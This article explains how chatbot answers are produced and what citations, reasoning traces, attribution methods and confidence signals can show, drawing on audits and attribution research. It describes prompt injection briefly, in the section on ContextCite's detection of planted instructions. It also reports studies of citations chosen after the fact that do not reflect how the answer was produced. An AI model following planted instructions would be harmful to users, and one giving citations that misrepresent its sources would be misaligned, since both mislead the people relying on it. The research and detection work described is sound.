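# Showing how a chatbot answer was produced: citations, reasoning, internal state and confidence

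## What happens between a question and a chatbot's answer, and what can be shown of it?

A chatbot is a program that replies to questions in ordinary language. Its main component is a large language model, which its developers have trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Most current chatbots combine the model with other software, such as a search engine, a store of documents or a memory of past chats. The reader sees little of this. A sentence in the answer looks the same whether it restates a web page, comes from patterns the model learned in training, or is invented.

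Makers of these tools therefore attach signals to answers. A signal is anything shown with an answer that helps a person judge how the tool produced it or how reliable it is. The most familiar kind is the numbered link to a source. The operator is whoever uses or supervises the tool and must decide whether to act on its output. Operators include a member of the public asking about a benefits deadline, a clerk who drafts replies to such people, a clinician who looks up a dose, and an auditor who reviews last month's answers, although most experiments on signals have put lay users in the role. Lawyers are operators too. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned attorneys who had submitted court decisions that an AI system had made up.

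### One question, followed through the system

A worked example for programmers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, shows most of the steps in answering a question about when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. Three parties may hold a record of each step: the user, the deploying organization that builds a product on the model, and the model developer that trained the model and usually runs it. In ChatGPT or Claude's own app, the deploying organization and the model developer are the same company.

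Before the question reaches the model, software puts other text in front of it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, assigns every message a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the organization deploying the chatbot, user messages from the person typing, and tool messages from programs such as a search engine. Users typically see their own messages and the replies, and sometimes the tool messages. The deploying organization can read the developer messages it wrote, but it may not know that OpenAI has added a system message.

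Some companies publish part of this hidden text. Anthropic's *System prompts* reproduces one version of the core instructions for the company's consumer apps, which applies in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic does not publish the versions for chats with web search turned on, so a user whose question about Shannon could trigger a search cannot look up the instructions sent with that question. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the published prompts also leave out the tool descriptions that the model receives. He got a list by asking Claude for one, but that list is itself a chatbot answer.

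The model's input also includes the conversation so far. Software splits all text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model can take in only a fixed number of them. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds that limit, the software drops part of it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant messages. The model's input can therefore differ from the chat on the screen, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know that messages have been dropped or which ones remain. A deploying organization that sends the history itself has an exact copy of what it sent. It can also insert "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. The input can also include material from outside the current chat. Anthropic's published instructions mention settings for searching past chats and for generating a memory from them.

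The model next either searches or answers straight away. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the page with the Shannon example, Claude searches when a request depends on recent or changing information and answers directly when it draws on stable knowledge, including established facts. Yet in the example the model searches for Shannon's birth date, which looks like an established fact. The same question could plausibly go either way, and the deploying organization can influence the choice through its instructions. According to OpenAI's guide to web search, the model also makes this choice in the company's newer programming interface, while the search model in the older one always retrieves something. The organization can tell afterwards whether the model searched by checking the response for a search call, but the user can tell only if the interface displays it.

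In the example, the model issues the query "claude shannon birth date" and the search returns a Wikipedia article. The software adds the retrieved text to the model's input, and the model continues writing from the expanded input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches passages relevant to the question and adds them to the input before the model answers.

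Who can inspect those passages depends on who fetched them. An organization that runs RAG over its own documents supplies the passages itself, as Anthropic describes in a separate guide, and can keep their full text. With Anthropic's web search, the organization can read the address, title and age of each page and up to 150 characters of each cited passage, but the page content is encrypted. OpenAI returns a log of actions (searches, pages opened, searches within a page) and the addresses of the cited pages. On request, it adds the full list of addresses the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations.

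A list of addresses doesn't preserve what the model read, because pages change. Newer Claude models can also write and run code that filters the search results, so that only part of them enters the model's input.

Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step working, before the answer and between tool calls. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. The deploying organization pays for these tokens and learns how many there were, but OpenAI's interface does not return the raw text. Some newer OpenAI models carry reasoning from earlier turns into later ones, so an answer can depend on working that neither the user nor the organization has seen. OpenAI's *Model Spec* explains that the trace is hidden because it may contain content that breaks the company's rules for answers and because competitors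 could profit from it. OpenAI gives outsiders a summary at most. Anthropic also returns a summary or nothing, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that the organization passes back in later turns.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the exception. Organizations that run OpenAI's open-weight models can see the whole trace, but the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells them not to show it to end users, partly because the trace might reveal the hidden instructions.

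The answer itself comes out one token at a time. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, write the process as

$$y_i \sim p_{\text{LM}}(\cdot \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{|X|}, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Here the $x$'s are the tokens of the input, the $y$'s are the tokens of the answer, and $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the model. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one and adds it to the answer. After "Claude Shannon was born on April 30," most of the probability presumably falls on "1916" or its first fragment. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives $p_{\text{LM}}(Y \mid X)$, the probability of the whole answer $Y$ given the input $X$. Whoever runs the model can save these probabilities.

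The process that produces an answer does not record which parts of the input mattered. The hidden instructions, the Wikipedia text and any reasoning all feed into the same calculation. Even a developer with every log would have to work out afterwards how each of them affected the answer.

Finally, the answer appears with its citations. In Anthropic's example, the answer says Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites Wikipedia. The excerpt attached to the citation gives his dates and is cut off partway through a list of his professions. It supports the birth date but doesn't mention Petoskey, so a user who wants to check the birthplace has to open the article. OpenAI requires any interface that displays web results to show citations as prominent, clickable links, so citations are the part of the retrieval record that users are most likely to see.

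### Support and influence

Suppose the user opens the article and finds Petoskey there. The citation is correct, but the article may not have influenced the answer. The model may have learned Shannon's biography in training and might have written the same sentence without searching.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that is asked for the capital of Germany and retrieves two documents. One states that the capital is Berlin, and the other praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first. It may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then cited a document that happened to agree, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The user sees the same answer and citation in both cases.

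A source supports a statement if the statement follows from the source's text, whether or not the model used it. The source influences the statement if removing or changing its text would change the model's probability of producing the statement. To test for influence, one can remove the text from $X$ and check whether $p_{\text{LM}}(Y \mid X)$ changes.

If training alone makes "Berlin" nearly certain, deleting the first document changes almost nothing, so the document supports the answer without having influenced it. Text can also influence an answer without supporting it. If a weaker model gives Berlin and Bonn similar probabilities, a document about Berlin's night-life could lead it to answer "Berlin" just by repeating the name, even though nothing in the document shows that Berlin is the capital. Hidden instructions often have this kind of influence. For example, an instruction to reply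 in one sentence affects every answer but isn't evidence for any of them. A reasoning trace can have it too, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat the model's own reasoning, like the documents in the input, as text whose influence one can measure.

An answer can also be false even when the source it cites supports it. If a retrieved page gives the wrong birth date, an answer that repeats the date and cites the page will be wrong, though its citation is correct.

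A citation or explanation is faithful if it shows what actually produced the answer, and merely plausible if it reads convincingly whether or not it is accurate. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. By that standard, a citation of the night-life document fails even where the document changed the model's answer, because the document does not support the claim. Only the general definition of faithfulness applies to signals that point to no source, such as a displayed line of reasoning.

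Faithfulness, meaning that the model actually relied on the source it cites, often matters little to someone who just wants the right answer. A user who can open the source and confirm the claim in ten seconds loses nothing if the model never relied on it. Wallat and colleagues argue from law and medicine, where the documents are complex and a reader may struggle to tell whether a passage supports the answer. There it helps to know that the model worked from the document rather than finding it afterwards. Faithfulness also matters to an auditor, because if a tool keeps giving a wrong deadline, correcting the cited page will fix the problem only if the deadline came from that page.

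### What each signal is for

Each kind of signal addresses a different question about an answer.

- What backs this claim? A citation points to a document that the operator can open and compare with the answer.
- What shaped it? A map of influential text marks the passages in the input whose removal would have changed the answer. Somebody has to compute it, since the process leaves no such record.
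- How did the model get there? Displayed reasoning offers an account in words, usually as a summary of the trace.
- What was happening inside the model as it wrote? A probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations, tries to read off a particular property.
- How sure is the model? A confidence score gives a number or a phrase, and its worth depends on calibration, the match between confidence and actual accuracy.
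- Is this its kind of question? A notice can warn of poor model fit, meaning that the question lies far from what the model's developers trained it on, tested it on or gave it access to.

An answer can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, an answer may correctly cite an outdated page, and a model may have high confidence in its answer to a question it handles badly.

### Trust and reliance

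Biswas and Lin follow the human-factors literature in treating trust as an attitude toward a system under uncertainty and reliance as a choice about how to act. In their example, an assistant tells a user that, according to an agency's official notice, applications close on Friday, but it doesn't show the notice. The user might ask where the notice gives that date, object that it gives Monday, or simply proceed. A user who proceeds is relying on the answer, whether or not they trust the assistant.

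At work, people's trust in a chatbot can easily differ from how they use it. A clerk with forty cases waiting may send an answer despite distrusting the tool, while a clinician may trust it but still look up the dose because the hospital requires it. Questionnaires about trust are therefore weak evidence of what people will do, and a chat log, which records the user's next message, is weak evidence of what they believed.

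Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so judging it requires knowing whether each answer was correct as well as whether the person accepted it. A signal that makes people accept every answer more readily will lead them to use more right answers and more wrong ones.

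## Does a citation show where the answer came from?

Developers attach citations to answers in several ways, and the numbered link looks much the same in each case. With some of these methods, the link has no connection to how the model wrote the sentence.

### How a citation gets attached

In the simplest method, the model writes the citations itself. The developer numbers the retrieved passages, and the model, following instructions or extra training, puts a passage's number after each sentence. The model predicts these numbers the same way it predicts words, so nothing guarantees that the cited passage is the one that influenced the sentence.

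Other systems match sources to text that already exists. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that takes a text and up to 200 reference passages. The service treats each sentence as one claim and cites the passages that fully support it, if the service's confidence passes a threshold (0.6 by default). In Google's example, the service has two passages about the film *Titanic*. It cites one for "Titanic was directed by James Cameron" but none for "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet," because that sentence is only half true. A person may have written the text, so these citations don't show how it was produced.

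Matching can also link a claim to the wrong passage. In another of Google's examples, the citation for "It was released in 1997" leads to a passage about the ship sinking in 1912, although the other passage gives the release date. This may be a mistake in the documentation, but a reader who followed such a link would find no support for the claim.

A third kind of tool returns the exact passage along with the answer. Anthropic's *Citations* describes one for developers who supply their own documents. Software splits each document into sentences. Claude then answers and writes its citations in a fixed format, and the software converts each citation into a quotation and a location, such as a page number or a range of characters. In Anthropic's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When the user asks about both colors, the software attaches the document's first sentence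 and its position, characters 0 to 20, to the words "the grass is green" in the answer.

Because the software copies the quotation from the document, the model can't misquote it. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic guaranteed that citations would contain "valid pointers" to the documents. A valid pointer leads to a real sentence, but Claude chooses which sentence to cite, and that sentence may not support the claim. In the current version, Anthropic warns developers who extract data with citations that some values may not have one. Developers can also give each document a title and a note on its context, such as "This is a trustworthy document." The model reads both, and they can shape its answer, but it can't cite them.

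Wallat and colleagues describe citations that a system adds after writing the answer as unfaithful by design, because they do not reflect how the model produced it. The matched passage may happen to be the one the model used, but a system that compares only wording would choose it even if the model had not used it. There are exceptions, such as the methods described in *C²-Cite* (2026) that trace sources afterwards from signals inside the model.

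Citations added afterwards can nevertheless do better on support. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B for nearly all the methods tested. Human annotators judged that the cited sources backed every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards, against 69% of answers in which the model cited as it wrote. The result varied with the task. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but produced only 27% of the citations on the dataset's reference list. Adding citations afterwards scored 75% for correctness and produced 74% of the listed citations. The paper recommends adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses. That makes sense if the reader wants support for the answer and gives up on learning where it came from.

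### Measuring support

Auditors usually measure support with two ratios:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their citations fully support}}{\text{statements that need a citation}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Suppose an answer contains four statements that need a citation. Two have one good citation each, one has a citation to an irrelevant page, and one has none. Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 2/3, or 67%. If the developer removes the irrelevant citation, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 50%. A tool that cites rarely can therefore have high precision while leaving most of its answer unsupported.

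Trivial citations can inflate precision too. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long the character Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice," which add almost nothing to the question, and none for "three months," the information the user wanted.

Both ratios come from an early audit of generative search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023). According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), the audit found that these systems often cited sources that did not support their claims. The 2026 paper also says that research on citation quality has neglected how much the list of sources changes when someone repeats a query.

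Newer audits still find many unsupported claims. At the request of the *New York Times*, the AI company Oumi ran one of the largest, on AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of Google's search results. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the method. Oumi entered questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers, and used one AI model to judge whether each overview was correct and another to judge whether the cited text supported each claim. Of 1,609 overviews from early 2026, 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. The cited text supported 67% of 4,876 claims.

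The 67% probably understates what a patient reader could confirm, because Oumi compared claims only with the text fragments that Google's links highlighted, and support may be elsewhere on the page. Oumi also excluded any overview with a citation that didn't lead to a fragment it could find. Oumi has an interest in the result because it sells tools for building such checkers. However, a hand check of 25 accurate overviews found that the support judge's error rates were about 3% or less. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for.

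The *Times* article, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, also reported that correct answers were less often fully supported after Google moved to a newer model. The share of correct answers lacking full support rose from about 42% in October 2025 to about 60% in February 2026. The article gave these figures as 37% and 56%, but Webb's breakdown shows that those are shares of all the overviews in the comparison, including the incorrect ones. The comparison covers only 158 questions, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

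One case from the article shows why it can be hard to say whether a source supports an answer. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. Of the three linked pages, one gave no date and another was inexact. The third, on Wikipedia, gave both years, so a reader who checked it for 1987 would have found that date.

Deep research systems, which run many searches and write long reports with citations, get widely varying scores on citation tests. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of public search and research tools, found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes two other tests. In one, the linked page supported between 78% of claims (OpenAI's Deep Research) and 94% (Claude with search). In the other, which used tasks from real use of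 the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tasks and scoring rules differ too much for a ranking. Such tests also tend not to check whether a cited address exists, and sometimes it doesn't. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a report in which Gemini 2.5 Pro supported a claim about counting bus passengers with a link that led nowhere.

An unsupported statement may come from a mistake in handling source material rather than from invention. In many research systems, several models, called agents, pass material to one another. Some summarize pages, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source systems on 20 research tasks and compared what each agent wrote with what it had received. Agents that condensed a single document made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9%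 of the sentences sampled, compared with 70.8% for the agent that wrote research notes in Nvidia's AI-Q.

The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its input did not support. In the rest, its input offered some support, but it relied on uncited notes, left out the citation or kept too few citations. In each case, a reader would see an unsupported claim, even if the system had read a page that supported it. An AI model made these judgments and matched human labels on 76% of a 50-sentence sample, so the shares are approximate. Hirsch and colleagues responded by telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and giving it raw excerpts instead of notes, and citation recall rose by 5%.

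### The planting test

None of these audits tests whether the model used the page it cited. Wallat and colleagues devised a test for that in 2024, reasoning that adding irrelevant text should not move a citation if the answer stays the same. Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for RAG, answered questions from retrieved Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin," to the end of another document and ran the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

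Those raw rates do not show how often the model would have cited the same document without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. For each question, they gave it five passages and told it to answer only from them and to end every sentence with exactly one citation.

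For each cited sentence, a program picked the four consecutive words with the most characters and appended them to a passage that the sentence had not cited. The model then answered again under the same prompt. The program found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the old one and checked whether it now cited the altered passage. The control was the same input without the four words. Khan and Bhuyan define the effect of planting as

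$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

where "cite" means that the model cites the altered passage.

In Khan and Bhuyan's main example, the question is who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model answers Heath Ledger and cites passage 1, from an article about Ledger that names the role and the film. Passage 4 summarizes the plot of a Batman television episode and mentions neither. Khan and Bhuyan add "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and ask again. With passage 1 still there, the model gives nearly the same answer word for word but now cites passage 4. In the control, they remove the four words, which restores the original input, so the model cites passage 1 again. They count the planted run as 1 and the control as 0.

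The control rate is always 0 in this version of the test, because the model picks the most probable token at every step, so the same input yields the same answer, and the program chose a passage which that answer did not cite. Subtracting the control rate matters more when the altered passage already supports a different sentence. On one dataset, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in its new answer in 58 of 69 cases (84%). But the control rate was 69 of 69, because the program had selected passages that were already cited, so altering the passages had, if anything, reduced the citations.

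The main results cover four sets of questions. NQ, QAMPARI and HAGRID draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth draws on other web text. The table also includes three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Here the reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct.

| Dataset | Base model (95% interval) | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
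|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0%, 52 of 371 (10.4–17.8) | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1%, 29 of 319 (6.2–12.0) | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8%, 64 of 433 (11.8–18.2) | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9%, 25 of 864 (1.8–3.9) | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven. Across all three datasets, the figure is 145 of 1,123, closer to one in eight. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell why the rate is so much lower on RAGTruth, and they warn against treating the rate on one dataset as a property of the model.

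No agent trained for correct answers did measurably better than the base model. R-Search did 3 points worse on RAGTruth, the only statistically significant difference. This is unsurprising because none of the rewards depended on the citation.

The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points. On NQ, where the base rate is 14.0%, it could have missed an agent that cut the rate by almost half. The agents were also trained to run their own searches over several steps, but here they received five fixed passages, and Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to about half of the QAMPARI questions. The agents might cite better when they search for themselves. All four models are small and share one origin, so the percentages are weak evidence about the much larger models behind commercial chatbots. Size alone may not solve the problem, since the 104-billion-parameter Command R+ had a higher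 raw rate, but the two rates are hard to compare because Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the old phrase.

### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan go further than the test supports when they conclude that, if a citation moves to the planted words, the original "was never evidence of where the answer came from."

In the Ledger example, the model may have taken the name from the Ledger article in the original run and then cited that article, which would make the citation faithful. In the planted run, it may have taken the name from the article again but cited passage 4 because that passage now contained the opening words of the sentence. The new citation is bad because passage 4 doesn't say who plays the Joker in the film, but that doesn't mean the original citation was bad too.

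The test does show that, in these cases, matching words could decide which passage the model cited. A citation chosen that way will often be right anyway, because a sentence usually shares words with the passage it came from.

The test can also miss unfaithful citations. The original citation of the Ledger article may have been a post-rationalization of something the model learned in training. If that citation didn't change after the planting, the test would not count it as unfaithful. So 14.0% is neither the share of unfaithful citations on NQ nor a reliable upper or lower limit on that share.

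Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions, because the prompt told the model to answer from the passages and the altered one does contain the planted words. They did not check a sample by hand to see how often this applies. The explanation seems weak in the Ledger case, where the planted fragment breaks off before naming a role, and stronger where the four words state a whole fact. The program also always put the words at the end of the passage, so a habit of citing whatever comes last could account for some of the movement in citations.

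A more direct test would change the cited passage, for example by replacing Ledger's name. If the model still answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the altered article, the citation would clearly be unfaithful.

### Does faithfulness matter to a reader who only wants support?

Whether the answer came from the cited source mostly doesn't matter if the reader opens the source and confirms the claim there. Missing support is also the better-documented problem. A third of the claims in Oumi's audit had no support in the linked text. In the planting test, about one Wikipedia citation in eight moved, and only after researchers had tampered with the passages.

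How a system found a citation can still affect how strongly it supports the answer. A system that writes an answer first and then looks for a page that agrees will often find one, even if the answer is false. If a model had produced 1987 for the Marley museum from its training, a search for a page that agreed could have found the Wikipedia page that gives both years. A reader who knows that a system chose its sources this way has reason to look for pages that disagree.

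Readers in a hurry are more easily misled. Khan and Bhuyan imagine someone who opens the cited passage, sees the claim's wording there and leaves reassured. A careful reader of the Batman summary would notice that it never mentions the film, but someone checking thirty citations might only scan for the name "Heath Ledger." A model that chooses citations by matching words will tend to pick passages that pass that check.

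## How can a system work out which text shaped an answer?

In the deletion test for influence, developers remove a passage and see whether the answer becomes less probable. They can do this for every passage in the model's input. Testing a passage in the training data this way would require training the model again without it, so most methods for training data estimate the effect or look for something easier to find, such as matching words.

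### Deleting text from the input

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a general method based on deletion. The method starts after a model has written a response $R$ to a question $Q$ using some supplied text $C$, which the paper calls the context.

Software first splits the context into sources, usually sentences. It then deletes a random selection of them, giving each sentence an even chance of staying. A list of ones and zeros, $v$, records which sentences stayed and which went. The model doesn't write a new answer. It only computes how probable the original response would have been with the shortened context:

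$$f(v) = p_{\text{LM}}(R \mid \text{ABLATE}(C, v), Q)$$

Here $\text{ABLATE}(C, v)$ is the context without the deleted sentences. The software repeats this with other random selections and then looks for weights that predict the results:

$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \cdots + w_d v_d$$

The left side is the logit of the probability, which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line and makes a linear fit more reasonable. Each weight $w_i$ is the influence score of one sentence. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes large weights, so a sentence gets a score of zero unless it clearly helps predict the results.

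The penalty suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. The penalty also keeps the number of deletions low. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. After 32 random deletions, the fit shows that two sentences account for most of the response. In theory, the number of deletions needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

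The same 32 runs can also score any single statement in the response. The software computes the probability of that statement, given the response up to that point.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues tested the scores on two small models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They deleted the top-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the response fell. With only 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, which included deleting sentences one at a time and choosing the sentences closest in meaning to the response.

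The method can also find text that an attacker has planted. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page or document, hoping the model will follow it. ContextCite gave the planted text the top score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On two sets of about twenty attacks on a smaller model, it did so 90% and 85% of the time.

In one of the misses, the smaller model had refused to summarize an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and the top score went to a sentence about a war protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text. A list of citations could not have revealed this, because there is nothing to cite in a refusal.

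### When two passages say the same thing

Deletion works poorly when the input contains the same fact twice. Suppose a model answers "The grant deadline is March 1" from three sources. An agency notice gives the date, a news story repeats it, and a third page lists office hours. The probabilities below are invented for illustration and are the same with or without the office-hours page.

| Sources left in the input | Probability of the answer (invented) | Logit |
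|---|---|---|
| Notice and news story | 95% | 2.94 |
| Notice only | 94% | 2.75 |
| News story only | 94% | 2.75 |
| Neither | 5% | −2.94 |

If a program deletes one source at a time, removing either the notice or the news story would lower the probability of the answer by one percentage point. The program would therefore rate both as unimportant, although the model would hardly ever give the answer if both were deleted.

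Random deletion does better because it sometimes removes both the notice and the news story. Fitting the weights to all the combinations, without the LASSO penalty, gives 2.94 each for the notice and the news story and 0 for the office hours. These scores correctly pick out the two sources that contain the date. But a straight-line formula can't represent the fact that either source is enough on its own, so the fit predicts that losing one would cut the probability from 99% to 80%, when the actual drop is from 95% to 94%.

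More copies make this worse. If a fact appears five times, a random selection removes every copy only once in 32 tries on average. There is a better than one-in-three chance that a run of 32 deletions never removes all five together, and then every copy could score near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected the method to struggle with repeated information, and suggest leaving a few deletions out of the fit to check whether it predicts their results.

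Search results often repeat information, since websites copy from one another. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured the effect of repetition on models that read long documents as images. For 41% to 56% of the 59 test items whose key fact appeared in more than one place, covering the expected location left the answer unchanged, but covering every copy changed it. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports the same weakness in methods that measure the effect of each piece of text separately.

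The model may also have learned a fact in training, as in the Berlin example, so ContextCite can give low scores to sources that support the answer. Earlier statements in the answer can also lower a source's score. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the second sentence follows from the first, so deleting the source of the birth year may have no measurable effect on the age.

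An interface that highlights influential passages will therefore sometimes highlight nothing. It shouldn't label such an answer "from memory," because the model may have been given several copies of the fact or derived the statement from something it had just written.

### Can deletion tell documents from memory?

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this by changing facts in the retrieved passages. They picked a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, such as a year, and replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, including the titles. Then they asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original.

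Across six open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of classifiable claims came from the model's memory rather than the passages. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

Abbas and colleagues tested whether attribution methods could separate the two groups. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method correctly ranks a random claim from one group relative to a random claim from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Deleting one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. The best approach, which compared the probability of the disputed word with and without all the retrieved text, averaged 0.79. Even that was too weak to act on, because memory-based claims are rare and most warnings would be false. Abbas and colleagues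 also point out that this comparison measures what the model had memorized, while the operator wants to know which source it used. A model can have a date memorized and still take it from the retrieved text, and *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models used the text 87% of the time when either source was enough.

The labels also have a weakness, because they depend on the size of the edit. When Abbas and colleagues changed a year by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases. When they changed it by 120 to 200 years, it did so in 16.3%. An implausible date seems to push the model back to what it learned in training, so the edit partly creates the behavior it is meant to detect.

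Asking the model whether it used the document would take less computation. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied what determines the reply in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. After a model had answered a factual question, they altered or removed its stored internal record of the document, then asked where the answer had come from. This never changed the reply, but replacing the stored record of the question and answer with one from another run with identical wording did. The model evidently replied without going back to the document, so an operator shouldn't mistake the reply for a new comparison of the answer with the document. The reply could still be right if the model had stored something about the source while answering.

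### Predicting deletions from attention

Running a model 32 extra times for every answer takes a lot of computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, reduces it with a method called AT2, which uses attention weights that the model already computes as it writes. Roughly, these numbers set how much information from each earlier token goes into the next step. A model computes many sets of them at once, in components called attention heads.

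Researchers have long used attention weights to judge which text influenced an answer, but averaging them over all the heads works for some models and fails badly for others. Heads do different jobs. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini reads a football report and says that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head gives high weight to the distances of his three kicks, while two others give high weight to apparently unrelated parts of the report.

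AT2 learns which heads to rely on. It gives each head one coefficient, $\theta_{\ell h}$ for head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and scores source $s_i$ by the weighted sum

$$\text{score}(s_i) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h} \, \text{Attn}(s_i)_{\ell h}$$

where $\text{Attn}(s_i)_{\ell h}$ is the attention that the head pays to the source while the model writes the statement. To find the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples, made 32 random deletions in each and adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted what the deletions did. That took about 64,000 runs of the model, but it needs doing only once per model.

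On question answering and summarization with two small models, AT2 performed about as well as fitting new weights to many deletions for each answer. It did nearly as well when trained on general examples as when trained on examples from the task itself. Scoring an answer took less than half as long as a single run of the model, while deletion required at least 32 runs. At that rate, the time saved makes up for the time spent on preparation after roughly 2,000 answers.

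The researchers also used AT2 to score the sentences of a reasoning trace from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Because AT2 learns from the effects of deleting text, it can't measure influence better than deletion does. If removing one of two identical passages doesn't change the answer, even a perfect prediction of that effect will be close to zero.

### Finding the answer's words in the training data

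None of these methods can identify a source outside the model's input. When a model answers from what it learned in training, the relevant text is somewhere in a collection that may contain trillions of tokens, and most developers keep that collection private. The Allen Institute for AI, however, publishes the full training data of its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches this data for the words of an answer while the user waits.

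For the largest of these models, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool can't scan all of it for every answer, so it uses an index prepared in advance. The index lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so the tool can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

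The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps those made up of the least common words, up to about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves at most ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how closely their words match the question and answer. For 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search and retrieval took 4.46 seconds on average. The tool ran on one machine with 40 terabytes of fast storage and no graphics processors.

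The user sees the answer with the matching phrases highlighted, more brightly where the documents seem more relevant. A panel shows an excerpt from each document. Clicking opens a longer excerpt and, for most web documents, the address of the original page. In one example, OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the user can open a training document that contains the same words.

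GPT-4o rated 63% of the documents at the top of the list as on topic. The rest shared a phrase with the answer but covered a broader or different topic.

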